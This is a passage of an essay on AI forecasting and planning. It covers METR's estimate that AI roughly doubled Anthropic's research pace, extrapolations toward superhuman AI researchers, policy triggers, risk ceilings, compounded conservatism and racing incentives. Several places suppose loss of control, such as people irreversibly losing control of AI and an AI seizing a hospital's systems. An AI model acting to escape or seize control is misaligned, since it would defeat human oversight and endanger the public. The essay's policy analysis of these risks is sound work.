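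Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's adaptation of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
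| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would be no surprise |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the pace also depends on what METR assumes about how hard the tasks are, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 therefore gives a better idea of how uncertain the benchmark-based estimate is. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

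Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting change in that rate look more likely.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but was very unsure. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff saw early signs that AI could make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people, but it could not do so yet,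 so METR was mostly measuring people who worked faster with AI's help.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including details of bottlenecks and estimates of how fast algorithms were improving. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

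Anthropic's interests are mixed. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like rapid progress. But its chief executive had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and doubling the pace of progress would bring Anthropic to a threshold in its own safety policy.

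METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic earlier, in a review published in May. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's case for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey in which it counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research a great deal before fully automating it, which METR thought it saw happening five months later.

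### A different answer from Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

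On 29 November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind had called AI's help in building newer models a major factor in the company's recent gains. This does not necessarily contradict the October report. Sarma and colleagues warn that a company may need to automate more of its research just to maintain its pace, because discoveries get harder to make. AI could then do much of the work without progress speeding up. The company may also have changed its mind, or its models may have become more helpful in the meantime.

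METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is between DeepMind's steady rate and the 1.9 for Anthropic. A planner who does not know which company will build the first dangerous system should not assume that the company will be a slower one.

### From a doubled pace to forecasts for 2027

If the pace of progress has doubled, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) worked out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

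Cotra first estimated how much faster algorithms were improving. Effective computation grows because companies use more computation in training and because their algorithms improve. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If total growth doubles to four units while training computation still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast as before. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as computation, the same doubling requires them to improve only two and a half times as fast. Cotra allowed for anything from two to three times.

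The second step goes from algorithms to the people who improve them. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the speed of progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra guessed that the labour speed-up needed by now is about tenfold, which she compared to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12, but that number comes from informal emoji polls, and METR gave it little weight.

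Cotra's "naive extrapolation" is that AI could reach superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If today's doubled pace doubled again each time AI made what used to be a year's progress, successive years' worth of progress would take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. The total would never exceed 12 months, however many years' worth were added. If the pace rose by only 20% each time, the next 12 months would bring about 2.2 years' worth of progress at the old pace, only slightly more than the two years' worth if the pace stayed doubled. The assumption about compounding therefore matters far more than whether the present pace is 1.9 or 2 times the old one.

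The AI Futures Project drew a similar conclusion. If AI caused 80% of an increase of 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. This is the speed-up that had less than a 4% chance in the group's August model. The group then tried several ways of predicting a superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Lifland and colleagues give these dates:

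| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the benchmark index adds to the speed-up | July or December 2027 |
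| Keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of the dates fall in 2027, in line with the group's overall forecast. The forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. However, the methods are not independent, because they rely largely on Anthropic's data or on METR's reading of it, and an error in either would affect several of them.

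The February date needs particular care because it comes only from runs of the group's old model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Those runs were rare, and their settings may be unusual in other ways. When the group also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later.

When a measurement is very unlikely under a model, either the measurement or the model may be wrong. Suppose the chance of such a speed-up really was 4% beforehand, and that METR would always report a real speed-up but would also report one 5% of the time when there was none. A reported speed-up would then have about a 45% chance of being real. Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model had predicted progress that was too slow. That is the more likely explanation, given how many AI forecasts since 2021 have been too slow, but it is still a judgement.

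### Reasons for doubt

Even if AI research is fully automated sooner, progress may not keep accelerating afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats these as separate questions. Progress keeps accelerating only if each link in a loop is strong enough: better AI adds research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in AI recently added a lot of labour. The second link is more doubtful, since researchers with plenty of ideas may run out of computing power to test them. A doubled pace shows that limited computing power does not prevent all acceleration, but a shortage could still appear later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration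 over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Davidson considers the third link only slightly stronger than before, and thinks runaway progress "could go either way".

Another objection is that AI deserves less credit than METR gives it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. This is separate from the computing power used for training, which METR had excluded as a cause. Tadepalli uses a formula that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and experimental computing power 0.45, and puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. As a rough check, if experimental computing power grew in step with AI's help, labour would account for 55% of METR's 80%, or 44% of the total. AI's own contribution would then have raised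 the pace to about 1.4 times the old rate instead of 1.7.

If Tadepalli is right, limited computing power for research would slow progress more than METR's figure implies. It would also make a runaway within months less likely, because a company can't expand its chip supply as quickly as it can improve its software.

Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly during the comparison period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it is. Nearly all the public evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and nobody knows how well results on these tasks predict performance on open-ended work. Even the clear tasks are becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

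These are good reasons to doubt a forecast of superintelligence within a year, but weaker reasons to keep planning for the old pace. Davidson expects that full automation of AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without runaway acceleration, and thinks that society could not handle that pace. A sensible planning assumption is therefore twice the old pace for ordinary schedules and three times for safeguards against irreversible harm. Planners should also prepare a way to stop quickly, in case progress is faster still.

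### How delay hides progress

The faster progress goes, the more of it happens between one look and the next:

progress missed = time between tests × speed relative to the old pace

| Time between tests | At 1.3 times the old pace | At twice | At three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 4 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Six months | 8 months | 1 year | 1½ years |
| One year | 1 year 4 months | 2 years | 3 years |

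If AI progress doubles in speed, what used to be a year of progress can go unnoticed between tests held six months apart. Sarma and colleagues therefore consider annual assessments too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend continuously tracking several indicators, including how long a task AI can complete, scores on private tests, and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them.

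The delay after a test also matters. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. If AI were progressing at twice the old pace, that delay would equal more than seven months of progress at the old pace. A warning this late is still useful for judging the company, but it is a poor basis for deciding what to do about the models.

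### Triggers and what they oblige people to do

A trigger is an observable result, chosen in advance, that requires a planner to change course. Triggers let people with different forecasts agree on a plan, since they only need to agree on what to do if the result occurs.

Yudkowsky's rule in *Creating Friendly AI* was to build each safeguard one stage before it is needed. Builders start on the next stage's safeguards when they reach the current stage, whatever the date. This works if each stage lasts longer than the safeguards take to build. Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build. If each stage lasts 18 months, starting one stage ahead is enough. If progress then doubles in speed, each stage lasts nine months, so the safeguard would be three months late and the builders should start two stages ahead.

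Sarma and colleagues propose that governments and other planners revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. The second may happen soon. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027. But the proposal requires only that planners revise their assumptions, which a government could do quickly without changing anything else.

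Anthropic's trigger is more precise. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 policy, it has two conditions:

- Anthropic sees or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- AI's automation of research could plausibly be the reason, instead of faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. Whether it has depends partly on the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with Anthropic's average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest earlier rate. If the fastest rate was 20% above the average, METR's figure of 1.9 would be about 1.6 by the policy's measure.

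A trigger also needs a rule for uncertain measurements. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had passed that level. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. A trigger that requires a best estimate above two would not have gone off, but one that goes off unless the company can rule out a doubling would have. As with dangerous abilities, a planner has to decide in advance whether the company must show that it has passed the threshold or that it hasn't. For a trigger that leads only to extra testing and preparation, "cannot rule it out" is the better standard, because a false alarm does little harm.

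Anthropic's 2026 policy firmly commits the company to a delay only in certain competitive situations. In other situations, the company could pass the threshold, say so publicly and continue at the same speed.

| Trigger | Who would notice | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes software projects of several weeks | Outside testers | Planners revise their assumptions |
| AI substantially automates over half of AI research | Mostly the companies | Planners revise their assumptions |
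| AI doubles the pace of progress at Anthropic | Anthropic, sometimes with outside reviewers | Depends on the rest of Anthropic's policy and on competitors |
| Risk from one company exceeds 1% a month (a proposal) | Outside assessors | The company slows down |

More public data would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic gives its own current figures and plans to have outside evaluators monitor them. Outside monitoring would matter most for computing power, given the check that Anthropic dropped during METR's visit. Each measurement could serve as a trigger if it had a threshold and a required response. For example, if AI began to lead more than a certain share of research projects,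 the company might have to stop using its newest model for research until outsiders had tested it.

The AI Futures Project has suggested several actions a company could take when a trigger is met. It could pause improvements to its best models. It could reserve at least 70% of its computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. It could also do its AI research with models at least nine months old, or keep risk below a limit, such as the 1% a month in the table.

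### When a risk limit and a deadline clash

A limit on risk may require a long delay, and a country or company that delays too long may lose its lead to a rival. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled when a regulator can promise both a maximum monthly risk of catastrophe and a maximum delay. The answer depends mainly on how much protection each month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

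In Gan's model, a company's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the company gives 45% of it to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research, and AI goes from an Automated Coder to beating top experts in 18 months. Gan estimates a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI during those 18 months, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk close to 1% and to delay no stage of progress by more than 12 months.

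Without protection, the final AI's monthly risk would be about 57 times the limit, so safety research must halve the risk about 5.8 times. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, and that research is as productive as Gan's main estimate, each halving takes 2.9 months and the company needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, including the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan's main estimate, no policy can keep both promises.

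| Productivity compared with the main estimate | Minimum time for safety research | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 23 months | 5 months |
| 0.5 | 34 months | 16 months |
| 0.25 | 69 months | 51 months |

These delays are too short in practice, because a company that puts all its computing power into safety research makes no other progress. Gan therefore looked at a policy that could work, in which the company first does only safety research and then develops AI along the same path it would have followed at full speed. After a year's growth in computing power, following that path takes one-eighth of the company's computing power instead of half, which leaves more for safety throughout. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least about 0.69 times the main estimate. At that level, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five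 years of AI services.

A regulator who wants to guarantee both promises must plan for the lowest productivity the evidence cannot rule out. Suppose productivity is equally likely to be half or one and a half times the main estimate. The average is then the main estimate, but a regulator who planned for it would break one of the promises half the time. Better evidence is valuable because it can raise the lowest plausible figure. If the regulator knew the main estimate was right, the company could do safety research alone for as little as 7.5 months, and customers would lose only 4.1% of the value of their services.

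Faster progress makes the clash more likely. If AI made the same progress in nine months instead of 18, the company would have 21 months, including the permitted delay. Safety research would then have to be at least 0.82 times as productive as the main estimate assumes, even if the final AI were no more dangerous.

The numbers are illustrative and based on one group's opinions, and the model has two larger weaknesses. Assessors would have to measure the monthly risk of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to do. Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from early systems will keep protecting people from later ones. DeepMind makes the same assumption of continuity, and a sudden jump could make months of careful preparation useless. The limit is also looser than it sounds, because a 1% monthly risk adds up to about 26% over 30 months.

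A regulator who cannot accept any delay could move computing power from customers to safety research without taking any from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates that this could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% if the company did most of the extra safety research early. Customers would lose 11.5% of the value of their services over the 18 months. Every stage of AI would arrive on time, but if safety research proved unproductive, the risk would be higher than the regulator had planned for.

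If the lowest plausible productivity is too low to meet both the promised risk limit and the promised deadline, the regulator has to decide beforehand which one to relax. Missing the deadline may let a rival take the lead, while exceeding the risk limit means accepting more danger from the company's own AI. A regulator who wants to keep the limit can also try to persuade the rival to slow down, since the rival's pace determines the deadline.

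## When cautious assumptions do harm

Planning for early, powerful and fast-improving AI can make things worse if planners do it badly. They may exaggerate one danger so much that they neglect a larger one, or set a standard that no design can meet. If a warning names a year and the year passes without incident, people may stop listening. Companies can also use a forecast of early arrival as a reason to build faster.

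### Margins that multiply

American cancer regulators were combining many cautious assumptions decades before anyone did so for AI. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated how much cancer a chemical would cause. The agency often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. It assumed that someone spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot, and that people were as vulnerable as the most sensitive animals tested. It also counted benign tumours as well as malignant ones.

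Each cautious assumption seems prudent, but the exaggerations multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and an assessor sets each at twice its expected value, the estimate is 32 times the expected risk. For one dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried only two values for each of three factors, and their highest estimate was 35,000 times their lowest.

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, also calls this "creeping safety". To see how quickly it grows, suppose each input has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Suppose also that the inputs are independent and equally uncertain. On the logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile of one input is 1.645 standard deviations above its median. With n inputs, the cautious values add up to n times that distance, but the standard deviation of the total grows only by the square root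 of n. The result is therefore this far above the median, measured in its own standard deviations:

distance = 1.645 × √n

| Inputs set at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the result | Chance that it is too low | Percentile to use for each input to get a 95th-percentile result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 | 95th |
| 2 | 99th | 1 in 100 | 88th |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 | 83rd |
| 5 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 | 77th |

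The effect is weaker if one input is much more uncertain than the rest. For example, if one of three inputs is three times as uncertain as each of the others, the result is at about the 99.3rd percentile.

An AI developer's safety margin also has three factors: the elicitation gap, growth before the next test, and growth while the developer installs safeguards. Suppose the best estimate of each is 2 and the 95th percentile is 4. A developer who uses the 95th percentile for all three gets a margin of 64, but the 95th percentile of the product is only about 27. The larger margin would trigger the warning much earlier, and probably more often for models that are far from dangerous.

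Nichols and Zeckhauser's main complaint is that cautious assumptions inflate some estimates more than others, which can lead planners to rank dangers wrongly. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the ranking would still be correct. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overestimate A twofold and B tenfold. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who bans B may push people towards A. The dangers people understand least are overestimated most, because they leave the most room for cautious assumptions. An AI company that compares worst cases will therefore tend to spend most on whichever danger it has studied least.

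A planner should be suspicious of any "conservative" figure that comes without a best estimate. Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend using the expected value, the average of the possible risks weighted by their probabilities. If there is a 90% chance that a chemical causes one cancer per 100,000 people and a 10% chance that it causes ten, the expected value is 1.9 per 100,000, about a fifth of the cautious estimate of ten but almost twice the most likely figure of one. Nichols and Zeckhauser also expect officials who learn that assessors always overstate risks to start discounting the figures by amounts they choose themselves. *On the use of conservatism in risk assessments* (2016) similarly recommends using best judgements and testing separately how much the answer depends on each assumption.

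#### The defence of cautious estimates

Finkel argues in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989) that the critics exaggerate too. Some took five cautious inputs, each with a 5% chance of being too low, and multiplied those chances together to conclude that the final answer has only a 1 in 3 million chance of being too low. That counts only the cases in which all five inputs are too low. The answer can also be too low because one input is far enough off to outweigh the other four, so the correct figure under the assumptions above is 1 in 8,500.

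An estimate that is probably too high can still be close to the mean. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes that Finkel mentions, only about one home in five had more than the mean level of radon, a radioactive gas, because a few very contaminated homes raised the mean. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* gives a more extreme case. If a lognormal estimate is uncertain by a factor of 25 in either direction, its mean is almost the same as its 95th percentile. A regulator who followed Nichols and Zeckhauser's advice to use the mean would then use roughly the "cautious" number anyway.

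Finkel adds that assessors leave out some factors that raise risk. In the 1980s they usually ignored the chemicals people breathe in while showering and assumed that everyone was equally susceptible to cancer. Some caution elsewhere in the estimate may make up for these omissions.

Finkel's best point is that choosing any single number means judging which mistake is worse. Choosing the 95th percentile treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate, and choosing the median treats them as equally bad. The same trade-off appears in the rule for choosing a readiness date. But this argument supports choosing one percentile for the final result, not a separate one for every input. Finkel wanted assessors to publish the whole range of uncertainty so that people could choose the degree of caution openly, and Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted something similar.

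The argument about averages applies to quantities like deaths, where the extreme values are the harmful ones. It doesn't justify moving an AI timeline earlier, because a timeline's long tail is in the late years.

### Standards that nothing can meet

Cautious requirements can also rule out every design. If each requirement eliminates half of the remaining designs, about one in a thousand survives ten requirements, and about one in a million survives twenty. A standard that every design fails doesn't help anyone tell good designs from bad ones, and builders may ignore it.

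Yudkowsky warned about this in 2001, just after the table of cautious assumptions. Besides the takeoff that begins in a very stupid system, he mentioned proposals to develop AI as a diverse population that would socialise and evolve, which he thought would make friendliness substantially harder to achieve. Builders can avoid both. A planner whose requirements look impossible can therefore ask which come from facts about the world and which come from design choices that the builders could change.

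He also advised designers not to give up on cautious assumptions too early, because designing for them "may not cost as much as you expect". His example was the requirement that a safety method also work on faulty hardware. He wanted builders to "oversolve" the problem, because there is always at least one surprise, and a plan that only just works will probably fail.

A planner can test whether a standard is too strict by relaxing one requirement at a time until a design passes. If relaxing an unlikely assumption is enough, the standard may be too strict, and the planner can openly accept the risk that the assumption turns out to be true and look for another protection against it. If designs fail even under likely assumptions, the standard may be correct, in which case nobody should build the system yet.

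### Years that pass quietly

In the Forethought essay, Ord worries that people will dismiss warnings about AI if a named year passes without incident. Academics may mean the year as a median, but he thinks most people take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". He expected some of this reaction in 2027, because so many people had heard of the *AI 2027* scenario and the media had often reported it as a sharp prediction.

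Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Even the most likely year can have a low probability. For example, Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution peaked in 2028 but put only a 27% chance on AI arriving by then.

How much trust a forecaster should lose depends on how the audience understood the forecast. Suppose a listener gives equal weight to Kokotajlo, who put the chance of arrival by January 2029 at 28%, and to a sceptic who puts it at 2%. If nothing happens by then, the listener's confidence in Kokotajlo should fall from 50% to 42%. If the listener had understood Kokotajlo to mean 90%, it should fall to 9%, and most of that loss would come from the misunderstanding.

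There is little direct evidence of how audiences react to missed dates. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) collects 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the catastrophe. Of the 79, 43% mentioned no uncertainty about the date, and forecasts that left out the uncertainty appeared in more search results. Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated failures can undermine trust in the underlying science, but they did not measure trust. Rode also points out that people can only observe a truly apocalyptic forecast when it fails, so the list does not show that every forecaster was foolish.

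Officials may dismiss a forecast before its predicted date arrives. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". He reasoned that no single model had taken off, that rival companies kept overtaking each other, and that models still needed people to prompt them and check their work (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*). *AI 2027*, published four months earlier, had put its takeoff in 2027. Sacks did allow that the situation "could change" (Axios, 2025, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*). He is one official and had other reasons to prefer light regulation, so this is weak evidence that the forecasts themselves reduced anyone's influence.

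Rode and Fischbeck recommend making smaller forecasts regularly, with stated uncertainty, so that people can learn how far to trust the forecaster. *AI 2027* partly did this by including figures for 2025, which AI Futures Project later graded. In February 2026 the group calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A reader who gave up on the warning at the end of 2027 would do so around the time this revised takeoff began.

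A forecaster can also say in advance what it would mean if the predicted events didn't happen in the year named. This matters more since Lifland and colleagues returned to 2027 in their November forecast. The original warning will look very good if they are right, but if 2027 passes quietly, they will have twice named a year in which the predicted events didn't happen.

The best argument for naming a year is that it gets people's attention. Far fewer people would have read a scenario with a wide range of dates in its title. But a scenario can name a year in its title and still give the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles in its public summary.

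### Early arrival as a reason to race

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, argues that the promise of imminent AGI skews many debates about AI's effects on society. Companies keep saying that AGI is very close, and this makes their present course look inevitable and essential to American dominance.

The companies' reasoning has some logic to it. Anthropic argues that if only the careful companies stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. For example, suppose a company has a 60% chance of building powerful AI first, and believes the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it gets there first and 20% if its rival does. Slowing down would reduce the company's own risk to 6% but halve its chance of being first, to 30%.

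| What the companies do | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 60% × 10% + 40% × 20% = 14% |
| The company slows down alone | 30% × 6% + 70% × 20% = 15.8% |
| Both slow down, and the rival's risk falls to 12% | 60% × 6% + 40% × 12% = 8.4% |

Slowing down alone slightly raises the total risk, although slowing down together would be much better than racing. Expecting early arrival strengthens the case for racing because it leaves less time to catch up after a delay. If arrival were further off and the delay reduced the company's chance of being first only to 50%, slowing down alone would lower the total risk to 13%.

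The argument also depends on the rival being more dangerous. With the original chances of being first, racing is better only if the rival's risk is above 14%. If both companies make this argument about each other, at least one of them is wrong.

Even so, people can want a race without expecting early arrival. In one post, Sacks dismissed the idea of a rapid takeoff and praised competition for helping America "win the AI race." According to Fortune (2026), he warned in January 2026 that pessimism about AI could make America lose that race. Others expect early arrival and want to slow down. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, and Anthropic's chief executive has called for an industry-wide slowdown. These cases cannot show how much early forecasts contribute to racing, but they do show that people's actions do not depend on the forecast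 alone.

American restrictions on chip exports may be a clearer example of harm, because they could help China if AI arrives late. Ord writes that the White House knew of this danger when it drafted the restrictions but was concentrating on short timelines.

If someone wants to speed up because powerful AI is near, but does not also want more safety work and a joint slowdown for the same reason, the forecast is probably an excuse. Keeping such forecasts quiet would not help much, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years by the time *AI 2027* came out. It would mainly deprive people outside those companies of a reason to prepare. Verifiable agreements between rivals to slow down together address the pressure to speed up more directly.

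### Resilience instead of drastic measures

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. They reject drastic measures against a superintelligence that may never exist. They argue that restricting powerful models to a few approved developers, for example, would do harm by concentrating power and creating single points of failure. They also think that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base such policies on it.

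They propose resilience instead, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Examples include stronger cyber defences, AI accident reporting and whistleblower protection. These measures are useful whether AI develops slowly or quickly.

Suppose a drastic measure does harm C if AI stays an ordinary technology, and prevents a loss S if it does not. If p is the probability that AI does not stay ordinary, the measure is worthwhile when:

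S ÷ C > (1 − p) ÷ p

If a forecast has a 50% chance of being right, the loss a drastic measure would prevent only has to exceed the harm it would do if the forecast is wrong. At 10% the loss has to be nine times as large as the harm, and at 1% it has to be 99 times as large. People who disagree about the probability will therefore disagree about many drastic measures, but they can still agree on measures that help whether or not the forecast is right. A drastic measure that does good under only one forecast is a warning sign for planners.

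The main reply is that resilience depends on people getting a chance to recover. They can restore a hacked hospital's systems from backups, but they may be unable to take control back from an AI that has seized it. If the possible loss is human extinction, S could be far more than 99 times C, and a small probability is enough to justify a costly measure, provided the measure would work. Resilience also takes time to build, so a society that expects AI to spread over decades may start too late.

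In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027* about where they agreed. They all accepted that AGI in a strong sense would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that governments should watch for runaway progress happening in secret. The two groups still expected very different futures, but someone who prefers resilience can support outside monitoring of AI companies and agree in advance on what evidence would justify stronger measures.

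### Caution that only sounds responsible

Some forecasters assume slow AI progress because fast progress sounds strange, and climate scientists may have had a similar habit. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) compared projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the models had predicted.

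The IPCC's first report overestimated both warming and sea-level rise, and later temperature projections were roughly right. Science Feedback, which asks scientists to check media articles, reviewed a newspaper essay claiming that climate scientists had badly underestimated the problem. One reviewer, Alexis Berg of Harvard, replied that climate projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. The evidence therefore suggests a modest and uneven bias toward underestimation.

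Brysse and colleagues call this tendency to underestimate "erring on the side of least drama". They suggest that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Fear of being called alarmist may strengthen the tendency. The explanation is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis and acknowledge that each underestimate may have had other causes.

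None of the IPCC's projections up to 2009 included the feedback from thawing permafrost, which contains more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. Thawing could release greenhouse gases that cause more warming and more thawing. AI that speeds up AI research is a similar feedback, and it is also hard to measure. A forecaster who leaves it out for that reason is in effect estimating it at zero, which is less defensible than a rough guess.

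A forecaster can detect this bias by listing what a forecast omits and noting whether each item would speed up or slow down progress. If nearly all the omissions would speed it up, the forecast is probably too slow. The same check can detect a forecast that is too fast because it leaves out shortages of chips, electricity or data.

Recent short-term forecasts of AI skills have mostly been too low, even if a sceptic can fairly say that most surprising claims turn out to be false.

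One safeguard is to have some people gather the information and others assess the risk, as Simon Sharpe recommends for climate change in *The Meaning of Conservative*.
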